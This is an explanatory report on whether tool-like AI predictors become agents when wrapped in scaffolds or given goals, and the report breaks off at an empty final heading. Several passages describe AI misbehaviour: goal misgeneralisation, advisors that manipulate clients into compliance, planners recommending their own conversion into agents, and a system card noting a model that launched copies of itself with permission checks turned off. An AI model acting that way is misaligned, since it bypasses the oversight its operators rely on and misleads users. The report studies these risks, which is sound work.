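# Can agents use non-agentic AI, and does giving a system a goal make it an agent?

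## What counts as an agent, a tool and an imposed goal

In AI safety research, an agent is roughly a system that chooses actions for the sake of their results. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about agents, because a system that competently pursues one outcome will tend to pursue other things nobody asked for along the way, such as resources or its own continued operation. Some researchers therefore want to build very capable AI systems that have no goals. One question is whether a person, a program or another AI could still use such a system to get the effects of an agent. Another is whether giving the system a goal makes it an agent, and whether it would remain one in situations unlike any it has encountered before.

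In this report, a predictor is a model that returns probabilities of statements or events and does nothing else. It answers only questions of the form "how likely is X if we do Y?" For example, a town council might ask how likely the high street is to flood tonight if the council opens the upper sluice gate, and the predictor might return 0.03.

Now an engineer writes a short program around the predictor. The program lists every setting of the town's sluice gates, gets the predictor's estimate of the chance of a flood under each, and sends the setting with the lowest chance to the motors. Ten minutes later it reads the water gauges, adds the readings to the predictor's input and repeats the process. The combined system keeps the high street dry and adjusts when the rain shifts, without anyone telling it what to do next. A program like this, which calls a model repeatedly and connects its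 outputs to the world, is a scaffold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conversion, in which somebody repeatedly asks a non-agentic model what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answers and feeds back what happened. The paper adds that a user could do this unintentionally.

So in this toy case an agent can use non-agentic AI, and the engineer has not changed the predictor. The second question is about the predictor itself, which stays the same however many times the scaffold calls it. But suppose the engineer then retrains it, raising its score whenever the street stays dry. A number that frightens the council into opening a gate early may now score better than an accurate one, and training will favour whatever produces such numbers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson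 and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from making predictions in order to influence events. Their safety argument covers the predictor, and they say that it does not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system.

The first question is about a whole system, meaning the model and the programs, tools and people that use its outputs, while the second is about one component. Two people can disagree about whether "the AI" is an agent because one means the predictor and the other means the system that moves the gates.

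### Three ways to define an agent

The textbook definition comes from decision theory, the study of choice. A rational agent acts as though it had beliefs (probabilities) and preferences (numerical utilities), and it takes the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ ranges over the available actions and $o$ over their possible outcomes. $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given an action, and $U(o)$ is how good that outcome is. In the flood example, the predictor supplies $P$, while the scaffold supplies $U$ (say, 1 for a dry street and 0 for a flooded one) and chooses the action. The predictor alone has something like beliefs but no options to choose between. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), a formal account of agents acting on partial information, likewise does not count a Bayesian reasoner as an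 agent.

The phrase "as though" is the weak point. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can read any system with outputs as pursuing some goal. On that reading, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises in mathematical terms, because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

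One repair is the definition adopted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), on which an agent would change its behaviour if it had information that its decisions now affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because, if its heating switch is connected to a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. A chess engine that works by looking ahead finds different moves if the rules for the knight change, and a route planner avoids a bridge that is marked closed on its map. Both pass, at least if displaying a move or a route on a screen counts as an action.

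The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the electricity through the circuits. From the design stance, the player works through the program. Both methods were already hopeless in practice for the best machines of 1971. The intentional stance works, and here the player assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, then asks which move is the most rational. Dennett left open in 1971 whether the machine "really" has beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

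This criterion excludes some things, although it may seem to include everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture hall, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern doesn't qualify, because that description predicts nothing the audience did not already know. A thermostat barely qualifies, with half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and Dennett saw "no magic moment" in the progression from thermostats to people. The route planner also qualifies, since the easiest way to predict its output is to ask which road is quickest.

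Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter test for attributing goals. A thermostat closes one switch in response to one reading, but an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubted that physiology would reveal anything these behaviours have in common. On that view, talk of goals is useful when it groups behaviours that a mechanical description leaves unconnected.

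Researchers also disagree about what success with the intentional stance shows. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats it as evidence of agency rather than what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to calculate from behaviour alone which description is more probable. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical about sorting systems by their behaviour, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

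This may not matter much for everyday purposes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it "is" one. That is good advice for a system whose behaviour people can watch, but it helps less with whether giving a system a goal makes it an agent, because that question is about situations nobody has watched yet.

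A third definition is therefore based on internal structure. Two sorting programs can return identical lists while working in different ways, and the essay *Behavior versus structure* applies this point to AI. It argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not guarantee such behaviour on others, but agent-like structure does. Researchers usually take this structure to have three parts: a world model for predicting the results of actions, a representation of a goal, and a search for actions that serve the goal. A thermostat has no world model and no search. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which approaches the topic from theories of mind, likewise reserves the word "agent" for systems that deliberate with an internal model, and treats calling a thermostat an agent as a broad metaphor.

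In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that explicitly searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, with its planning implicit in what it has learned. The two might play identically on ordinary positions, and Dennett's player would treat them alike. If a rule changes, the search program needs only the new rule. The network may have learned something flexible or a very large stock of habits, and we can't tell which from its play on ordinary positions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular and can mislead us about what happens inside a system.

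Dennett had a partial answer. He argued that rich behaviour requires complex internal organisation. A thermostat with eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, for example, would need far more complicated insides. But he also warned that a real pattern in behaviour does not prove that a matching pattern exists in the head, and called the reasons for believing in such a matching pattern less than overwhelming. It is still an open question whether patterns in AI systems' behaviour are matched by patterns inside them.

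The route planner is the oddest case. It has a map, a destination and a search, so it meets all the structural conditions and has a clearer claim to be an agent than the chess network, yet nobody worries about it. A yes-or-no definition seems unsuitable here, so the rest of this report treats agency as a matter of degree. An agent selects actions, based on what it represents about the world, to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and it can do this more or less. A non-agentic system maps inputs to outputs without selecting the outputs for their effects on the world.

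### More or less of an agent

The most developed account of agency as a matter of degree comes from LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio's group is trying to build a capable AI without goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency depends on three things, each of which can vary in degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits that preference. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing any one of the three substantially reduces the risk. Even a brilliant system with a goal cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and if it has many affordances but no goal, it has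 no reason to use them in any particular direction.

This accounts for the route planner, which searches well but only over one narrow kind of knowledge, and can only draw a line on a map. This also shows how easily agency can change without anyone altering the model. The predictor's only affordance was displaying a number on a screen until the engineer connected it to the motors.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three terms to define. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier that simply learns to fit its data is not goal-directed, but one that puts double weight on one class does have a preference. That conclusion seems hasty, because a hospital might weight a tumour detector this way when a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. The detector would then favour one label, but it would not act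 to make tumours more or less common. The question of whether giving a system a goal makes it an agent is about preferences over what its outputs cause, not a bias in the outputs themselves. In what follows, goal-directedness means the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about a particular outcome.

### Two meanings of "tool"

People often say that an AI system is only a tool. Sometimes they mean that it has no aims of its own, and sometimes they mean only that someone uses it. In the second sense, nearly anything can be a tool, even something with its own aims, such as a hunter's dog.

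Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person who acts or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, the predictor is not an agent by itself, but it is part of one if we draw the boundary to include the scaffold and motors.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues for the first meaning. It holds that AI systems are complex tools with no agency in any meaningful sense, because their "intentions" come from outside. But where a goal comes from is a separate matter from how it affects a system's behavior. A chess engine's moves serve its goal even though its programmers chose that goal. Miehling and colleagues usefully distinguish autonomy in means, where a system works out how to reach a given goal, from autonomy in ends, where it generates the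 goal. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, likewise accepts goals that are given or generated by the system. *AI Narrative Breakdown* also requires conscious decision and responsibility, which is a fair use of the word "agency" but a different subject. Its further claim that AI systems have no internal representation at all is empirical and looks wrong, since List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark that found representations of space and time inside language models.

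In the software industry, "agent" and "tool" have narrower meanings. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any function that the model can ask a program to run. This definition describes the whole system, and the model within it may or may not be much of an agent by itself.

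### Four places where a goal can enter

An imposed goal is one that comes from outside the system. The second question is whether imposing a goal produces agentic generalisation, meaning that the system continues to pursue some goal competently in situations unlike those in which the goal was imposed. What this would look like depends on where the goal was introduced.

The goal can be a line of code in the surrounding program, as with the sluice gates. Generalisation is then a property of the whole loop. If a dam breaks upstream, the loop keeps working to the extent that the predictor's numbers stay accurate and some gate setting would help. Deleting the program ends the pursuit of the goal but leaves the predictor unchanged.

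A goal can also be the criterion in a search. A procedure, rather than a person, generates the candidate plans and keeps whichever scores best, as route planners and look-ahead chess programs do. Such a search generalises if it finds high-scoring plans for new maps and positions, including plans no human had in mind. A search for ways to keep the high street dry might produce a plan that floods the next village. The search can find such plans even if the model that scores them doesn't want any of them carried out.

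The third place is the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives to a language model. "You run the town's flood defences; keep the streets dry" changes neither the program nor the model's weights (the numbers set by training), yet it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Fornasiere and colleagues attribute this to imitation, because the model continues text as people would, and people are agents. Agentic generalisation would mean that the model keeps working towards dry streets over many steps, even in situations the prompt didn't cover. Measuring that is a separate problem. A new prompt can also give the model a different goal a minute later.

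The last source of an imposed goal is the training reward. Developers score a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. A goal learned this way isn't stored in a line of code or text that someone could delete, and it stays with the system in deployment. If the goal generalises, the system pursues it competently in new situations without any reward, but it may not be the goal the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues discuss this in the 2025 paper as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the water gauges stood at street level in every training run. A controller that learned to keep the streets dry would earn the same reward as one that learned to keep the gauges dry. If the gauges were then moved up onto a bridge, the controller that learned to keep them dry would let the high street flood.

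## Building an agent from parts that are not agents

The engineer with the sluice gates needed only a short program to make a predictor part of an agent. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether people would write such programs, and whether it matters if they do. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, a charity working on the dangers of superintelligent AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that it could be a tool like Google Maps.

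### Tool AI and AI services

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the software has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no utility that a trick would increase.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that both begin by calculating, from a set of data, which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps in the code, they can replace "execute" with "display". Karnofsky thought almost all software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily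 have listed its top answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that maximises a parameter, so it already has an imposed goal in the form of a search criterion. The programmers have removed its ability to act, not its goal. The claim that the tool won't deceive anyone depends on a narrower fact: the tool scores routes, but doesn't score the ways of displaying a route by what the driver does next. A program could start scoring displays that way without gaining any new ability to act.

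One objection was that a tool would need to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work from the data it had and tell the user what further data would help. It might also take a fixed set of simple, safe actions on its own, such as sending queries to Google, and programmers could give it more freedom as they gained experience.

Karnofsky's claim about separating the steps has held up fairly well. In many current systems, a language model writes a command as text and a scaffold runs it, so a developer can have the scaffold print the command instead. But the display is less informative than Karnofsky hoped. Google Maps has a score for every route it compares, whereas a neural network that proposes a single action may have no scored alternatives to show.

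Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied similar thinking to the whole AI industry. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing set of services, each with a bounded task, including the service of developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many. A favourite example was a translation system, which could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but whose task ends when it outputs the translated text. Optimising the system for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on translating.

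Drexler also divided a task that seems to need an agent, designing a complex piece of engineering, among several components. One turns a client's wishes into a rough description, and another turns that description into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. None of these components has the task of steering the world towards some state, even though a factory may later build the chosen design.

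But Drexler recognised that AI services and agents can coexist. A complete set of services would include building agents, some of them dangerous. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and wanted more study of how interacting services might accidentally start to behave like an agent. The picture of many specialised products is now dated, since one general model can write code, search the web and operate a computer. An AI system is now more likely to consist of a general model, a scaffold and some tools.

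### Dividing agency between a user and a system

In the forum essay *Decomposing Agency* (2024), the user owencb lists four things an agent needs. The first two are goals, such as a cup of tea, and implementation capacity, the ability to act (here, hands and legs). The third is situational awareness, an understanding of the relevant parts of the world, such as where the kettle is. The fourth is planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that serve its goals in that situation. In a person, all four may be tangled together in one brain, but separate things can supply them.

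People already divide agency in several ways, and an AI system can take the place of the helper in each.

| Arrangement | What the user supplies | What the helper supplies | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, knowledge of the situation, action | Plans | A coach |
| Planning oracle | Goals, action | Knowledge of the situation, plans | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment |
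| Agentic tool | Goals, the choice of task | Action, with some local knowledge and planning | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | The executor of a will |

A planning advisor relies on the user's description of the situation. For example, a chatbot that suggests how to ask for a pay rise has only what the user typed about the job and the boss, and the user can compare its plan with what they know. A planning oracle gathers its own information about the situation. This makes it more useful but harder to check, just as few patients can tell whether a doctor has read a blood test correctly. An agentic tool also acts. It is like an employee building a website who may not know why the company wants one, but can still work out what to do when the payment page breaks.

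The user in these arrangements doesn't have to be much of an agent. owencb gives the example of a publicly traded firm, considered purely as a legal entity, with its board of directors as the planning oracle. The firm has no thoughts, but it comes with the goal of maximising shareholder value, which the directors have a duty to serve. They choose the chief executive, whom the firm formally appoints. The board gets some of its knowledge from employees and may pay headhunters to find candidates.

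The firm shows that something can have a goal it could never pursue alone, but not that an agent can consist entirely of non-agents. Directors are people with their own goals, such as keeping their seats, which is why conflicts of interest are a concern in firms.

owencb thinks an AI system could, in principle, supply plans without having any such motives. People can answer "How would I break into this house?" without wanting to burgle it, and a homeowner may ask it to fit better locks. A planner might still have habits, like a friend who never suggests anything illegal, but a habit of that sort is much less worrying than a hidden aim. In practice, though, developers might find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally making it goal-directed.

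### A predictor, a utility and a few lines of code

A simpler construction has no directors in it. Suppose a program has to get a parcel across town every morning. It calls a predictor, $Q$, much as the sluice-gate program did:

1. List the available routes.
2. Ask $Q$ how likely the parcel is to arrive on time by each route.
3. Multiply that probability by the value of punctuality and subtract the cost of the route.
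4. Choose the route with the highest result.
5. Send the van.
6. Record what happened, and include the record in the next morning's query.

If $v$ is the value of arriving on time and $c(a)$ is the cost of route $a$, the expected utility in the third step is

$$EU(a) = v \cdot Q(\text{on time} \mid a) - c(a)$$

Route A is on time with probability 0.9 and costs 50. Route B is on time with probability 0.7 and costs 20.

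| | Chance of arriving on time | Cost | Expected utility if punctuality is worth 100 | Expected utility if punctuality is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 130 |
| Route B | 0.7 | 20 | 50 | 120 |

The program sends the van by route B when punctuality is worth 100 and by route A when it is worth 200. The choice changes at 150, where A's extra 0.2 chance of arriving on time is worth its extra cost of 30. The predictor returned 0.9 and 0.7 in both cases, so the van's route changed only because someone edited the value of punctuality in the program.

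The sixth step lets the program adapt. Suppose punctuality is worth 100 and the van gets stuck in roadworks on route B. The program includes the record of this in its next query, and $Q$ now gives route B only a 0.4 chance of being on time. Route B's expected utility falls to 20, so the program switches to route A, which still scores 40. The prediction changed because the query now included the roadworks. Nobody retrained the predictor or edited the utility.

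The goal is in the number $v$ and the line that subtracts the costs. The predictor $Q$ has no built-in preference for punctuality, so a rival who wanted the parcel to arrive late could use it too. If lateness is worth 100 to the rival, route B scores 10 and route A scores −40, so the rival's program sends the van by route B.

As with the sluice gates, only the whole system is an agent, and a very modest one. It fits the textbook definition literally, and it passes the test Miehling and colleagues use because it responds to the roadworks. It also has an agent-like structure, with the world model in the predictor, the goal in the utility and the search in the comparison of routes.

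The few lines of code are trivial, and all the intelligence is in $Q$. A better predictor therefore makes a more capable agent with the same code, so a company that releases an excellent general predictor has given its users most of what they need to build an excellent general agent.

The construction depends on $Q$ giving the probability that the parcel arrives on time if the program sends the van by route A, whatever the usual reasons for choosing that route. Suppose drivers in the past took route A only on quiet mornings. A predictor that had learned only from their records might give route A a 0.9 chance of on-time arrival because the mornings were quiet, and the program would then send the van into heavy traffic on a busy Monday. Feedback helps because, after a few weeks, the records include trips that the program chose.

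The example is also easy because somebody wrote down both routes. If a plan involves 20 decisions in a row with ten options each, there are $10^{20}$ plans, far too many to ask about one by one. A practical system needs a way to generate promising plans, and it may come up with plans nobody had in mind, including plans to create another agent.

### Why users close the loop

Karnofsky's tool would stop after the fourth step and show the user both routes. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives two reasons why people will not limit the tool to those four steps.

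The economic reason is that people slow the process down. Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up part of a process, shows by how much. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, then the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

This never exceeds $1/h$, however large $s$ becomes. Gwern applies this limit to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the process. A competitor without the overseer doesn't have this limit.

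As the machine improves, the person also has less to contribute. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the human picked among them. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. Users also rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants directions in order to reach the destination. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure towards agents to persist.

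Drexler agrees about fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not about strategy. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that a person can choose among them in very little time compared with how long the strategy will last, so $h$ is tiny in Amdahl's terms. For example, officials have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, though it allows for an almost immediate response. Drexler seems right about the time, but good options are only useful to someone who can tell them apart. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's worry that a tool's summary might leave out the one drawback that people would care about.

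Current products are somewhere in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, describes a system that can ask the user questions while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answers. If the user never replies, it makes sensible assumptions where it can and waits only on consequential decisions. OpenAI also uses an automatic reviewer that can refuse the model's actions. A person still has a say, but over far fewer steps than in Karnofsky's proposal.

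A model that writes code can also bypass the permission step that separates proposing an action from executing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions cases in which the model launched further copies of a model with permission checks turned off. Anthropic found this and related workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than any independent goal.

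Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, as well as faster. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run will learn more than one that cannot. For example, suppose points between 0 and 1 are labelled "no" below some cut-off and "yes" above it. A learner given random points needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to find the cut-off to within $\varepsilon$. A learner that chooses the midpoint of the remaining interval each time needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000.

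Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that no human game had reached. Similarly, a data set of random robot arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that learned only from that data would learn very little about gripping.

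Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data for the agent to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. That may be right about capability, but the tool was attractive because it doesn't choose its answers for their effects on the user, and an agent that only answers questions still can.

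Some of the examples use the word "action" very loosely. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others, as an action. But a predictor that attends to the word "roadworks" has not selected an output for its effect on the world. The examples are good evidence that choosing data and computations helps, but fewer of them, such as AlphaGo and the robot arm, show that acting in pursuit of an outcome helps. Even in those cases, Drexler would distinguish development from the finished product, because developers can train a Go program through millions of games and then sell something that only displays a recommended move.

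### What tools add to a model's scores

Most of Gwern's evidence dates from 2022 or earlier. Developers now often test the same model twice, once answering from its own reasoning and once inside a scaffold that lets it use tools repeatedly. A common test for this is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields.

The notes in *Humanity's Last Exam* describe how Anthropic ran the exam on Claude Mythos Preview. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. The scaffold condensed the record of the model's work whenever it reached 50,000 tokens (word fragments), and a run could continue up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts. Answers copied from such sources counted as wrong. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, with figures from Powerdrill's *Can Claude Opus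 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex Break 40%*, and Claude Mythos 5, with figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a share of the questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

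Tools helped every time, so Gwern was right that a system does better when it can choose what to look up and what to calculate. The gains are moderate, though, and a better model can improve results more than a scaffold does. For example, Claude Mythos Preview without tools outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

The shrinking gains don't show that scaffolds are becoming less important. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 63.8%, 63.6% and 65.0% with tools, nearly the same as the two Mythos scores. The exam may therefore have a practical ceiling at about 65%, perhaps because some of its questions are faulty. If it does, the gap between scores with and without tools had to shrink as the scores without tools rose.

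The comparison also combines two differences, because the model with tools has more information and selects which information to get. A fairer test of Gwern's claim would include a third condition, in which a fixed program fetched the same number of web pages for every question. Karnofsky also allowed a tool to send queries to Google, so a system that searches the web, runs a calculation and displays an answer might still count as a tool on his account, even though it contains a loop.

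Adding more scaffold can improve results further. The same *System Card* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked together. The failure rate fell by a little under half, from 12.0% to 6.7%, though this presumably took more computation.

Some tasks have no single-answer version to compare with. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks by operating a computer, so the model needs the result of one click before it can choose the next. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If a person had to approve the steps and this added 40 minutes to every task, Astra would take about 80 minutes and Sol about 115. Astra would then be about 1.4 times as fast as Sol, instead of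 almost 1.9 times.

Longer jobs make approval even less practical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step, and those checks give the model better feedback than a person watching it work could.

Agents can be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of independent measurements, reports that the model took an average of 44.1 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the company's index of benchmarks. That made it the most expensive of the 73 models compared and one of the slowest. The price is good for a task that would take an engineer a day, but not for one that would take ten minutes. So the economic argument for letting a system run without a person approving each step doesn't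 hold for every task. It is strongest for long tasks with many steps, where a person would have the most approving to do.

### Keeping prediction separate from action

In each row of the exam table, adding tools improves the whole system's score without changing the model's weights. This suggests a reply to Gwern. Competition may favour systems that act, but it doesn't follow that every component must select its outputs for their effects. A delivery company that wants to beat its rivals needs accurate probabilities from $Q$, which an honest predictor provides.

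Drexler works out what separation requires when the component gives advice to a person. Suppose a client follows advice $a$ with probability $r(a)$, and gains nothing by ignoring it. If developers optimise the advice for results, its score is

$$r(a) \cdot EU(a)$$

and the advisor can raise that score by making the client more likely to obey. If they optimise for results on the condition that the client follows the advice, the score is just $EU(a)$. The probability of acceptance has dropped out, so there is nothing to gain from manipulation.

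With punctuality worth 100, route A is worth 40 and route B is worth 50. Suppose the client dislikes the tunnel on route B, and would accept route A with probability 0.9 but route B with probability only 0.5. An advisor optimised for results scores 36 (0.9 × 40) for recommending A and 25 (0.5 × 50) for recommending B, so it recommends the worse route. It would score even higher, 45, if it exaggerated the dangers of route A until the client accepted B with probability 0.9. An advisor optimised for results conditional on acceptance recommends B, because 50 is more than 40.

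This bears on one of owencb's examples of a planning oracle, a medical AI trained on which recommendations to patients led to good outcomes. A treatment can only help patients who take it, so this training could favour recommendations that frighten people into compliance. Developers could remove that incentive by scoring only the cases in which patients followed the advice, but they would then have to correct statistically for the differences between people who follow medical advice and people who don't.

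Predictions can still have effects when prediction is kept separate. Gwern points out that Google Maps and Waze change the traffic they describe, because so many drivers follow their directions. If a thousand delivery programs all learned that route A had a 0.9 chance of being on time, they might all send their vans that way and block it. The predictor would have influenced the world even though no one trained it to. Separation does rule out training that rewards the predictor for that influence.

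Separation may not survive in the market either. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advisors may succeed over the most accurate ones, as already happens with news. Separation can also require more computation, because a program built around a predictor has to run the predictor for every option it considers, while a model trained to act can produce one action directly.

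It might also reduce capability, but the scores above don't measure by how much, because both columns of the exam table use the same weights, and those weights come from models that aren't pure predictors. OpenAI, for instance, lists reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the methods used to train GPT-6 Astra. A direct test would put two versions of one model in the same scaffold, one trained only to predict and the other trained on the results of its actions. AlphaGo is a reason to expect the second version to do better at games, where a program can play millions of times and every game has a clear result. The outcome is less clear for work such as running a town's flood defences, where mistakes do serious damage and the system can't practise on real floods.

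## When a goal is the criterion in a search for plans

The delivery program compared only the two routes that somebody had typed in. But a town council that asks how to keep the high street dry all winter wants the system to come up with the options as well as judge them, which requires a search.

Karnofsky once wrote out the difference in pseudo-code, which Yudkowsky (2012) quotes in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Karnofsky had criticised. In the pseudo-code, one function predicts the outcome of an action. A loop then goes through every possible action, calculates the utility of each predicted outcome and keeps the best action so far. The last line reports the winner to the user. For a goal such as a dry street, the predictor returns $P(\text{success} \mid p)$ for whatever plan $p$ someone gives it, while the loop returns

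$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in C} P(\text{success} \mid p)$$

where $C$ is the set of candidate plans. The predictor gives its number for good and bad plans alike. The loop returns only the plan with the highest score, and that plan can be terrible in any respect the score leaves out.

Yudkowsky objected that no real planner can go through every action. Route-finding programs often use shortcuts that guarantee only that the path is within a known factor of the best one. On harder problems, the answer depends on both the goal and which plans the algorithm can easily generate. Yudkowsky added that a planner able to beat humanity at hard problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Its candidate plans would then include new programs.

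A question can also call for this kind of search. "Which plan is most likely to work?" has a true answer, so a perfectly honest system that answers it does the same job as the loop. In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a commenter wondered whether a question-answering AI trained only for truth could still push the world in some direction when people used its answers in the obvious way, such as by loading the code it recommends into a robot. It could if people asked it questions like which plan is most likely to work.

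### The planner as one of the resources

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a strong enough planner will tend to recommend turning itself into an agent. The argument has five steps:

1. Someone asks a system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the energy, money and influence they have.
2. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
3. The system is itself one of the resources, and an unusually effective one.
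4. For almost any goal, the most effective way to use the system is to run it as an agent with that goal.
5. So the best plan is to run the system as an agent, and the system returns that plan.

This might not be explicit in the plan. For example, the plan might be to copy the system's software into another agent, or to have people consult the system constantly and always do what it recommends.

Despite the essay's title, none of these steps requires the system to want anything. It only has to sort plans by score. When a reader objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one, Armstrong replied that it could simply be listing plans by quality. A further suggestion, that the system might be motivated to hide what its plan would do, does assume that it wants something. But even without a motive, the system could hide the plan's effects if the score depended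 on how people react to the plan.

The argument is weaker where it depends on what the system knows. A planner can recommend itself only if its candidate plans include some that use it, and a route planner has no such plans. The claim about "almost any goal" is also open to dispute. One commenter thought agents are harder to predict than tools, even for another AI, so a planner would recommend building more tools and making sure they report truthfully. That would be right wherever the unpredictability lowers the chance of success enough. Armstrong said the argument certainly holds in a toy case, and the real question is how far it generalises.

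The researcher Nate Soares gave a separate reason to expect such plans, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022). Hard plans are too big to write out in advance. A complete plan for a research project with 20 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, has to cover $2^{20} - 1$ situations, which is more than a million. A plan to run each experiment, look at the result and decide what to do next is short, but someone or something has to make the decisions. Soares therefore expected that a planner given a hard enough task would either fail, propose running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for observations and return one action at a time. This seems right about hard plans, but the reasoner could be a person. Whether the best plan runs the system depends on whether the system would make better decisions than the people available.

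### A plan that runs the planner

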